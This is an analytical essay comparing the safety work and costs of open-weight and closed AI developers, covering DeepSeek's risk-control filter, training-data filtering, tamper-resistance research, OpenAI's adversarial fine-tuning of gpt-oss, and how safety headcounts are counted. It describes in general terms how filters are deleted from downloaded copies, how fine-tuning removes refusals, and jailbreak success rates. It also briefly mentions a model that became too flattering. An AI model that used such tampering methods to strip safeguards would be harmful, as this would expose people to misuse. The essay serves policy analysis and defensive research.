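Whoever controls the computer can disable the filter by deleting the instruction that runs it, or by loading the weights with another program that has no filter. This requires no retraining and doesn't change how the main model works. A hosted service has a similar instruction in its code, but users cannot edit it because the code is on the company's machines. Probes like Anthropic's would be no harder to remove from a downloaded copy, because a separate step still has to read the probe's score and stop the answer.

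A developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, instead of relying on a separate instruction that users could delete. Further training can undo the refusals, so before release the developer has to make this tampering as slow and expensive as it can.

Meta trained its Llama models to refuse some requests and also offered a "safety layer", but Transformer points out that this layer was an optional download that users had to install themselves. Meta's own researchers found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious requests up to 26 per cent of the time. They wrote that they expected people to add guardrails "as a best practice in all deployments". It is reasonable to expect this of a bank building a customer-service assistant, because the bank has a reputation to protect, but a fraudster has good reason to leave the guardrails out.

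### DeepSeek with and without its filter

DeepSeek provides the best evidence of how much difference this makes, because it publishes its weights, runs its own service, and has tested the same models both ways. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The version of its paper published in *Nature* that September was the first peer-reviewed study of the model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 is no longer a current model, but few developers have published a comparison as direct as the one in the paper's safety report.

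*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the "risk control system" on DeepSeek's own service. After each exchange, software compares the user's request with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the request and the answer to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that lists eleven safety standards. The service uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. Sending only flagged exchanges to V3 saves computing power, but a harmful request that contains none of the keywords would not reach V3.

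DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. They then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its classifications matched people's in more than 95 per cent of the cases DeepSeek sampled. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers and refusals for R1 and V3, first without and then with risk control.

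| Test and model | Unsafe, model alone | Unsafe, with risk control | Refused, model alone | Refused, with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, R1 | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Direct questions, V3 | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| With jailbreaks, R1 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| With jailbreaks, V3 | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

Risk control removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers to direct questions. With jailbreaks, it removed about 95 per cent, mostly by refusing to answer. Someone who runs R1 without a filter has only the protection shown in the "model alone" columns, regardless of how many people DeepSeek employs to look after its own service.

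DeepSeek's risk control filter also hid a large difference between R1 and V3. On DeepSeek's service, with the filter on, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 4.3 per cent of the time with R1 and 2.3 per cent with V3. Without the filter, the figures were 85.9 and 36.4 per cent. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so open release cannot explain the difference. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 29.7 per cent of the jailbroken questions, about the same as GPT-4o's 30.4 per cent. More safety training before release might have made R1's downloaded copies considerably safer.

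DeepSeek's other results also suggest that the filter is useful, but they need more careful interpretation. On six public sets of safety tests, R1's average score rose from 85.9 to 95.0 out of 100 with risk control. All of that rise came from one set, HarmBench, where the score went from 35.0 to 89.3. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly there on questions about intellectual property. For example, it would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when it should have refused. The rise is therefore little evidence of how well the filter guards against more serious dangers.

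In another test, with 9,330 questions in 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2 per cent without risk control and 85.9 per cent with it, close to the 88.3 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek awarded five points for a safe answer and four for a refusal, so a service that refused every question would have scored 80 per cent, more than R1 without risk control.

All these tests come from DeepSeek, which had an interest in making its service look good. DeepSeek did disclose that its scores for other companies' models include the effects of any external safeguards those companies use, a problem that affects many such comparisons. A fair comparison would set Claude's score against that of R1 with risk control, or test both models without filters, but outsiders cannot test Claude without its filters.

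*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. But a safeguard in front of o3-mini rejected 44.8 per cent of the test inputs, apparently before they reached the model. The study therefore partly compared OpenAI's service with DeepSeek's model. Its result is a good reason for caution about running R1 without a filter, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI trained its model more carefully.

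*DeepSeek-R1* recommends that other companies hosting the model set up a similar risk control system and includes the full review prompt for them to copy. They would have to compile their own keyword list, because the paper describes DeepSeek's only in general terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and does not require a host to follow this advice.

### What Chinese rules require of hosted services

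In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public needs a filter, whatever its own views on safety. Seven national authorities jointly issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to internal research and use. They therefore cover DeepSeek's chatbot but not a researcher who runs R1 in her own laboratory.

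The duties resemble the service-side work of a closed developer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a translation of the rules, which require a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model with further training, and report to the authorities. The provider may also warn users who break the law, limit what they can do, or cut off their access. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules and order corrections, and in serious cases can order it to suspend the service.

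In China, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register and pass a security assessment before launch, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A recommended national standard covers 31 kinds of risk and calls for monitoring after launch and a way to respond quickly to emergencies. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) explains that this standard has become the working benchmark for registering large models, so in practice companies have to take it seriously. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label the text, images, audio and video their services generate, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

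DeepSeek and Alibaba have legal duties towards the users of their own services, and someone has to carry them out, so publishing their weights cannot explain a small safety staff. It is hard to say how many people this work takes, because neither the keyword check nor V3's review needs a person for each conversation.

Some of the staff who do this work may not be doing what people elsewhere call safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Interim Measures require content to be consistent with "core socialist values" and that the duties serve the state's control of content. DeepSeek's eleven standards cover weapons, self-harm and fraud, but they also bar the model from teaching people to get around network restrictions. If DeepSeek published a safety headcount, it might include political censors as well as people who prevent fraud, and a European reader would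 probably want to count only the people who prevent fraud.

The duties can also fall on other companies. A Chinese cloud company that offers the public a chatbot based on R1 is itself providing a service, so the law requires it to have its own filters and procedures for complaints and reports, which DeepSeek could only recommend.

### Incidents before release

The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 was a service incident, because customers misused a model through their accounts. Other incidents happen while a developer is training or testing a model, so they can occur even at a company with no customers.

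Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of its agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Staff mean to seal the test network off from the internet but misconfigure it. The agents could then break into a real company's systems, and the developer might not notice for days.

Developers can run risky tests on models they plan to publish, too. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained one version of it on biological threats, with web browsing, and another on hacking challenges.

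A break-in like the one imagined here could happen whether or not the developer keeps its weights private, and the response would cost no less if it published them afterwards. Staff would have to stop the agents, work out from the logs what they had done, notify the victims, repair the test environment and decide when it was safe to continue. An open-weight developer that trains capable agents and tests them with real tools needs people who can do this work. It may need fewer of them if its agents are weaker or it runs fewer such tests, but not because of how it releases its models.

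An open-weight developer has an additional reason to investigate a fault thoroughly before release, because it cannot restrict the model afterwards as a closed developer can. Anyone who downloads the model and trains it further as an agent can also have an accident of this kind, and the original developer may never hear of it.

### Who pays for the work

A developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing avoids many of the costs in a closed developer's safety budget. It doesn't have to run classifiers on live traffic, investigate customers, review bans or answer police requests for account data. It still has to pay for safety work before release and for dealing with incidents in training and testing. It also needs someone to receive reports of faults in published models, prepare corrected versions and warn the companies that host the models.

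If the developer also runs a chatbot, it has to do most of the work it would otherwise avoid. The closed developer in the earlier example had 70 people working on service-side safeguards. If an open-weight developer's chatbot had a tenth of the traffic, seven people would probably be too few, because building and testing a classifier takes about as much work for a small service as for a large one. A ready-made classifier could save some of this work, but the developer would still have to investigate attacks and handle complaints.

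When other hosts take on the cost of safeguards, their combined spending can exceed what the developer saved. Suppose again that building and testing safeguards costs 5 million dollars a year and running them adds 1 per cent to the inference bill. A closed developer with a bill of 100 million dollars would pay 6 million. If ten hosts shared the same traffic equally and each built its own safeguards, each would pay 5.1 million, for a total of 51 million. Few companies would spend 5.1 million dollars to protect a service with an inference bill of 10 million, so many would probably do less or nothing.

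It would be much cheaper overall if the developer built one set of safeguards and published it with the weights. The developer would then pay 5 million and the ten hosts 100,000 each, bringing the total back to 6 million. Alibaba's work on Qwen3Guard is a step toward this. Such spending belongs in the developer's safety total even though it protects services the developer does not run. Someone who assumed that open-weight developers have no use for classifiers would overlook it.

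Hosts still have to accept their share of the safety work. China's Interim Measures require this of hosts that serve the public, but DeepSeek's advice and OpenAI's warning are not binding. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands, in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong. A company might download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, offer it without a filter, and assume that the original developer took care of safety.

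## Safety work that open release requires before the release

A developer that wants to protect every copy of an open-weight model, including copies on other people's machines, has to do so before publishing the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, test versions that its own staff have altered, and widen access in stages. It can also mark the model so that people can later recognise modified versions that others publish. Closed developers can do most of this too, but if these measures fail, they can still use classifiers and ban accounts.

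### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase, in which it is trained to predict text. Safety training comes later and mostly changes how the model responds, so the knowledge stays in the weights and a little further training can bring it out. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts, so anyone who wants the model's help with that subject has to train the model on it. That should be harder than bringing out knowledge that is already in the weights.

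In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the text for some of the models and left it unfiltered for one.

Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training set. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document the list flags, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text.

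Filtering the training text with a classifier took about 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model. The filtering ran for a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about 6,000 dollars at an illustrative price of 2 dollars per chip-hour. The percentage should be lower for a bigger model trained on the same text, because the classifier's work depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model. Staff time probably costs more than the chips, since biologists have to label examples before anyone can train the classifier.

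The table shows how the models scored before anyone tampered with them. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either biology test. In the second test the model rates each answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to pick the right answer by elimination.

| Training text | Biology, options visible | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
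| Filtered by the list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by the list, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Filtered by the list and the classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were visible. General knowledge hardly changed, but a filter this broad also discards a lot of harmless biology, and standard tests may not reveal everything the model lost.

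O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing biology back in, using 305 million tokens of relevant text over about 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten according to the researchers. They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands.

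Some researchers think good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. One team reported spending more than $200,000 to make biology questions and documents, along with similar material on other subjects. Material about real weapons would take more expertise, though nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it in a document. It seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour, since other groups that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same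 knowledge.

OpenAI had less success when it filtered data for gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two scored about the same.

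I would not read this as a refutation of filtering, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much data rather than too little, while OpenAI left half of some datasets in place. A model may learn a fact just as well from half as many documents. The comparison with o4-mini also cannot isolate the effect of the cut, because the two models differ in other ways. Both teams could truthfully report that they filtered biology data, but an outsider comparing their budgets would not learn from this that one filter worked much better than the other.

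### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining. For a model that already exists, researchers have tried to remove knowledge (unlearning) or to train the model to resist later tampering. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals only when a dangerous subject comes up. Other methods simulate tampering during training and reward the model for withstanding it.

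These safeguards tend to perform better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Qi and colleagues found that claims that a safeguard was durable often failed when the test conditions changed. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that results depend heavily on the settings of an attack, and that a safeguard that stops one kind of tampering may fail against another. Safeguards that withstand tampering longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

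O'Brien and colleagues first found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on questions that showed the answer options. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

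The filtering results make the picture somewhat less pessimistic, since 10,000 steps is far more than several hundred. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models, and they say other attacks would probably get more out of them. O'Brien and Casper also worked on the 2026 review, so it is not an independent check. Results in the filtering study also depended on test conditions. One kind of attack on the models' internal signals worked surprisingly well when the answer options were visible but failed when they were hidden.

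Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall, and circuit breaking also made the models worse at using dangerous information from documents. None of the combinations withstood an attack that both retrained the models and supplied them with such documents. Teaching the models false biology often raised their scores on the dangerous questions instead of lowering them.

Cost figures are harder to find for this work than for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method partly because it needed so much computing power. A developer also has to pay for testing under many conditions, since a single favourable result means little, and accept any loss in the model's general ability. At present, the work mostly delays attackers.

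### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers usually test the model they are about to release and report how often it refuses harmful requests. This test misses the main danger of an open-weight model, because the people most likely to cause serious harm will alter the model before using it. Wallace and colleagues built altered versions of gpt-oss-120b to measure that danger.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. It made one version as capable as it could in biology and another in hacking. It trained a third to stop refusing requests while keeping its general abilities.

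OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model could give novices real help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was a point ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final model instead of a near-final one, reports that o3 scored higher on that test too. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model was about level with o3 on average.

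The altered model answered some written questions about biological threats better than human experts, but was worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. The altered model scored below o3 in hacking, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often by a small margin. It scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss as released. OpenAI had not given the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss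 added.

The timing also affected the result. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The same model would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had released it a few months earlier.

SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang were outside reviewers of the study. They read an early draft and confidential details, and could question the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. It added training data on laboratory mistakes, updated a virology test and stated its assumptions about attackers more clearly. It also built a new test from 52 laboratory procedures not available online.

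OpenAI rejected a recommendation from reviewers to use stronger software around the model in all tests, because it expected little gain. It also declined to drop an imperfect laboratory test from its risk thresholds or to run an extra comparison of how open and closed models refuse requests. The reviewers commented on the methods, while OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged whether the altered model had reached "High" and concluded that it had not.

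OpenAI gives no total cost for the study. The paper has five authors and thanks about 30 other people, though many of them probably helped only briefly. Specialists added to the cost, since OpenAI needed 12 biologists with doctorates to set a human benchmark for the new laboratory test and 19 scientists to set one for an older test.

The study's conclusions could also become outdated. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple and some of their measurements were noisy. Attackers may do better as methods improve, and they can apply the new methods to files they have already downloaded.

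### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can learn more about a model by letting people use it before publishing the weights. It might start with selected testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. After a weekend of real use, OpenAI noticed that GPT-4o had become too flattering. An open-weight developer that hosted its model for two months could find the same kind of fault and correct it before release.

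The developer could also let outsiders fine-tune a hosted copy of the model and watch what they try. Casper and colleagues point out that developers would usually not want to block harmful training data at this stage, because they would then learn less about what people will do with the published weights.

During the trial, an open-weight developer has most of the costs of a closed developer, including computing power and staff to monitor use. A company with a popular chatbot can use its existing staff and systems, but a university laboratory would have to build a service or find a partner. Both must also delay the release, which may put them at a disadvantage if a competitor is about to publish something similar.

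Some technical methods offer a compromise between hosting a model and fully releasing it, but none is ready for general use with large models. A developer can keep some of the weights on its own machines, but this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing part. It can tie the model to special secure hardware, which many users don't have. It can also encrypt the model, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

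Staged release is probably better at revealing accidental faults and common misuse than at exposing determined attackers, who can wait for the download.

### Tracing derivatives

Once people modify a published model, it can be hard to tell where a file came from. Tracing a file's origin can help the developer find out how far its model has spread, enforce a licence or warn companies that use it about a fault, but it does not stop anyone from using a copy.

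One approach is to give the model a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies it. Some watermarks depend on software that runs while the model writes, so users can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, for example by making the model respond unusually to a particular input. These are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging with another model can make current watermarks in generated text undetectable.

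Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to check whether they are related. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models in a day. The methods also have trouble with models that have several parents and models trained to imitate another model's answers.

In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove to outsiders that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without certain dangerous documents. These proofs still require far too much computation for training runs with trillions of tokens.

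The developer pays to add a watermark once, but searching for derivatives becomes more expensive as people make more of them. Sharing sites and independent researchers can do some of the searching, since they can also examine published files.

### Costs that come once per model

Apart from tracing and the staff needed during a staged release, most of these costs depend little on how many people use the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about 4.2 million dollars at the same illustrative rate of 2 dollars an hour. Filtering at 0.83 per cent of that would cost about 35,000 dollars. Suppose the developer also spends 1 million dollars on computing to test altered versions, and employs 15 people for half a year at an annual cost of 400,000 dollars each. The total is then about 4 million dollars, whether the model has a thousand downloads or ten million.

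The closed developer in the earlier example spends 5 million dollars a year on building and testing safeguards, plus 1 per cent of its inference bill. Over three years of service, that comes to 18 million dollars if the annual inference bill is 100 million, and 45 million if it is 1 billion. The open-weight developer's cost stays at about 4 million however popular its model becomes, so its lower spending does not by itself show that it skipped any work.

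An open-weight developer's safety costs rise when it releases more models, because each one needs testing, although the developer can reuse some of the work, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o filter. Spending is also likely to rise before each release and fall afterwards, so someone who looked only at a year with few or no releases might wrongly conclude that the developer had lost interest in safety.

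A safety cost that doesn't depend on how much a model is used is hardest on small developers. Four million dollars is nearly the computing cost of gpt-oss-120b's training run, but only 1 per cent of the cost of a 400-million-dollar run. A developer may also not discover that its filter failed until training is over, and it might then have to train the model again. The filtering that cost 35,000 dollars could then lead to a second training bill of 4.2 million.

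The developer has to pay for safety work before it knows whether anyone will want the model, and downloads bring in no money directly. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. Much of the benefit of these safeguards goes to people who will never be the developer's customers.

### How much evidence a release needs

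A developer cannot repair downloaded copies of a model, which is a good reason to demand more evidence before an open release. Suppose an open model and a closed model both have safeguards that fail on 2 per cent of harmful requests. The closed model's developer corrects the fault after a month, but people keep using flawed copies of the open model for two years. If both models receive the same number of harmful requests each month, the open one gives 24 times as many harmful answers. It would match the closed model's total only if its safeguards failed on about 0.08 per cent of harmful requests.

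Showing that a model has a very low failure rate takes far more testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, testers need about 150 random attempts without a failure. To be equally confident that it is below 0.08 per cent, they need about 3,600. Even that result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers look for whatever works instead of trying things at random, and with an open model they can also change the weights.

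The argument is much weaker for a model that can do little harm, since even two years of misuse may not matter much. It is also weaker when an equally capable open model already exists, because attackers could use that one instead. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open release, a series of small steps could eventually make very dangerous models freely available. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

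Delaying a release keeps the benefits of a stronger open model from hospitals and independent researchers. A higher standard is therefore easiest to justify when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability and clearly more capable than the models people can already download.

Even better tests may not be able to show that a model is safe before release. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang also notes that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

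Zhang proposes that before testing, developers describe the technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time of the attackers they are worried about. This would make the limits of a test clearer, though it would not prove that a model was safe. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss, for example, apply to an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, and less to a government that could spend a hundred times as much.

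If the results are still unclear after testing and a staged release, an open-weight developer has to decide whether to publish the weights anyway or keep the model closed.

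## How headcounts and shares change with what is counted

An outsider can find out roughly how many people work at Anthropic and DeepSeek, but it is much harder to find out how many work on safety. Even with the same staff lists, two careful analysts could disagree about which company has the larger share of its staff working on safety.

### Published staff and spending figures

Anthropic has published much more about its finances since it decided to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator, describing its business and the risks to investors. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, cites the filing for a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September.

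Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its revenue of 16.3 billion and operating loss of 693 million imply operating expenses of about 17 billion, so computing made up a little over half.

Safety spending is harder to find. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relies on Reuters' review of an earlier draft, reports that Anthropic did not disclose in that draft how much it had spent on safety research. But Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

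Anthropic wrote the prospectus for people who may see safety mainly as a cost, and Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down how much it is willing to spend on safety. A developer may want to give investors a low figure and legislators a high one, and both could be true if safety has no fixed definition.

Some costs would not appear in a safety budget. Anthropic disclosed in the public filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and the delay may have cost far more than the salaries of the people who recommended it.

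The figures for DeepSeek are older and less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up* cites a Financial Times report from early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 160 employees, while OpenAI had around 2,000. In June 2026 DeepSeek said it planned to at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*. The company did not give its current headcount. Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación* adds only that press reports had put the number below 200 the year before.

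Dividing Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 by DeepSeek's 160 gives a ratio of 33 to 1, but the two counts are more than a year apart and DeepSeek's may have doubled in the meantime.

Epoch AI has compared Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. Both went public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch estimated Anthropic's figures from press reports and could not separate staff costs from other costs. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars and each category's share of total expenses.

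| Expense | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

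Epoch's breakdown has no line for safety, because safety work falls into every category. The salaries of people who test models count as staff costs, and the chips they use count as research and development. Classifiers add to the cost of serving users, and a contract with an outside testing company probably falls under "other".

The table has no line for safety spending, but it still shows how much a safety share would depend on the total used. If MiniMax and Z.ai had each spent 3 million dollars on safety salaries in the periods covered, that would have been about 1 per cent of total expenses at both companies, but 6.3 per cent of staff costs at MiniMax and 4.2 per cent at Z.ai. Both companies publish weights, so the way they release their models does not explain this difference.

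The two Chinese companies spend a much smaller share of their budgets on serving users. Classifiers that raised the cost of serving users by 1 per cent would have cost Anthropic about 27 million dollars in 2025 and Z.ai about 90,000 dollars in six months. Open release may explain some of the difference in budget shares, but Z.ai had revenue of only 27 million dollars in those six months and may have had few customers.

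A safety budget's share of spending also depends on which estimate of total spending is used. Epoch put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, while the company's draft prospectus gave operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Part of the difference may be depreciation, since Epoch started from a projected loss that excludes it. A safety budget of $500 million would be 5.2 per cent of Epoch's total and 4 per cent of the prospectus figure.

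### Two firms of different sizes

Suppose a closed firm has 2,000 staff, including 700 in research and development and 200 in safety. Of the safety staff, 90 do service-side work, and the other 110 also count as research and development staff. An open firm that hosts nothing has 200 staff, including 160 in research and development. Eight of those 160 also count as safety staff, and the firm has no others in safety.

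| Comparison | Closed firm | Open firm | Closed firm's share relative to open firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety staff, as a share of all staff | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2.5 times |
| Safety staff without service-side work, as a share of all staff | 110 of 2,000 (5.5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 1.4 times |
| Safety staff without service-side work, as a share of research and development staff | 110 of 700 (15.7%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 3.1 times |

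An analyst who calculates safety staff as a share of all staff gets 10 per cent for the closed firm and 4 per cent for the open one. The open firm has no service to police, so she then leaves out the closed firm's 90 service-side staff. This reduces the gap from 6 percentage points to 1.5, and she might conclude that hosting explains three quarters of the original gap.

But she has left the rest of the closed firm's service business in the total. The closed firm has 1,300 people outside research and development, including salespeople, customer support, accountants and lawyers, who make up 65 per cent of its staff, compared with 20 per cent at the open firm. If she divides by research and development staff instead, the shares are 15.7 and 5 per cent, a wider gap than she started with.

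Her first correction biased the comparison in the open firm's favour, because it removed the safety staff whom the service needs but kept everyone else who works on the service. Removing those 90 from the total as well makes little difference here, since the closed firm's share would be 110 of 1,910, or 5.8 per cent.

Research and development staff are the better basis for comparing safety work before release. They build the models, so the share of them working on safety shows roughly how much of the development effort goes into it. This share is also less sensitive to commercial success. If the open firm hired 200 people to sell consulting, its safety share of all staff would halve to 2 per cent, but its share of research and development staff would still be 5 per cent.

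Companies define research and development differently, though. If the closed firm also counted 300 engineers who build its apps as research and development staff, its share would fall from 15.7 to 11 per cent. Nearly everyone might count as such at a firm like DeepSeek, which the Financial Times' sources described as focused on developing models and in no hurry to make money from them.

When a safety team is small, its percentage can also depend heavily on a few people's job titles. If the open firm reclassified two data engineers who filter out dangerous documents as safety staff, its team would grow from eight to ten and its share would rise from 5 to 6.3 per cent. The same change at the closed firm would raise its share from 15.7 to 16 per cent.

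### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

Training a model to follow instructions more closely improves the product and makes the model less likely to do something its user didn't want. Training it to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer helps a lawyer who relies on it and may protect a patient who asks it about medicine. A developer could count such work as safety, capability, or partly both.

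Anthropic had to choose what to count as safety work when it reported that 6 per cent of its research and development compute in a week of July 2026 went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and evaluation among the work counted. Anthropic classed computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and so called its figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

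If work that advanced safety and capabilities equally had used another 10 per cent of the compute, Anthropic's rule would still give a safety share of 6 per cent. Counting half of that work as safety would give 11 per cent, and counting all of it would give 16 per cent.

Different counting rules can reverse the order of the two firms in the example. If 40 of the closed firm's 110 remaining safety staff do mixed work and the firm excludes them under Anthropic's rule, safety staff make up 70 of its 700 research and development staff, or 10 per cent. If the open firm counts mixed work as safety and finds 12 more engineers who do it, its share rises to 20 of 160, or 12.5 per cent. The open firm then appears to give safety a higher priority than the closed firm does, although the staff at both firms are doing the same work as before.

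Anthropic's rule makes it harder for a company to inflate its total by relabelling ordinary product work. But someone still has to judge whether a project advances both aims equally, and a slight change in that judgement could move a large project from one category to the other. The rule could also exclude useful work from the safety total, such as a safety team's method for making models more honest that also makes them more accurate.

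Small developers are probably more exposed to this problem. A company with thousands of employees can have a separate team for safety training, while at a company of 200 the same engineer may write both examples of refusals and coding exercises. A count of job titles, like the one Glass.ai made from LinkedIn profiles, would leave out that engineer.

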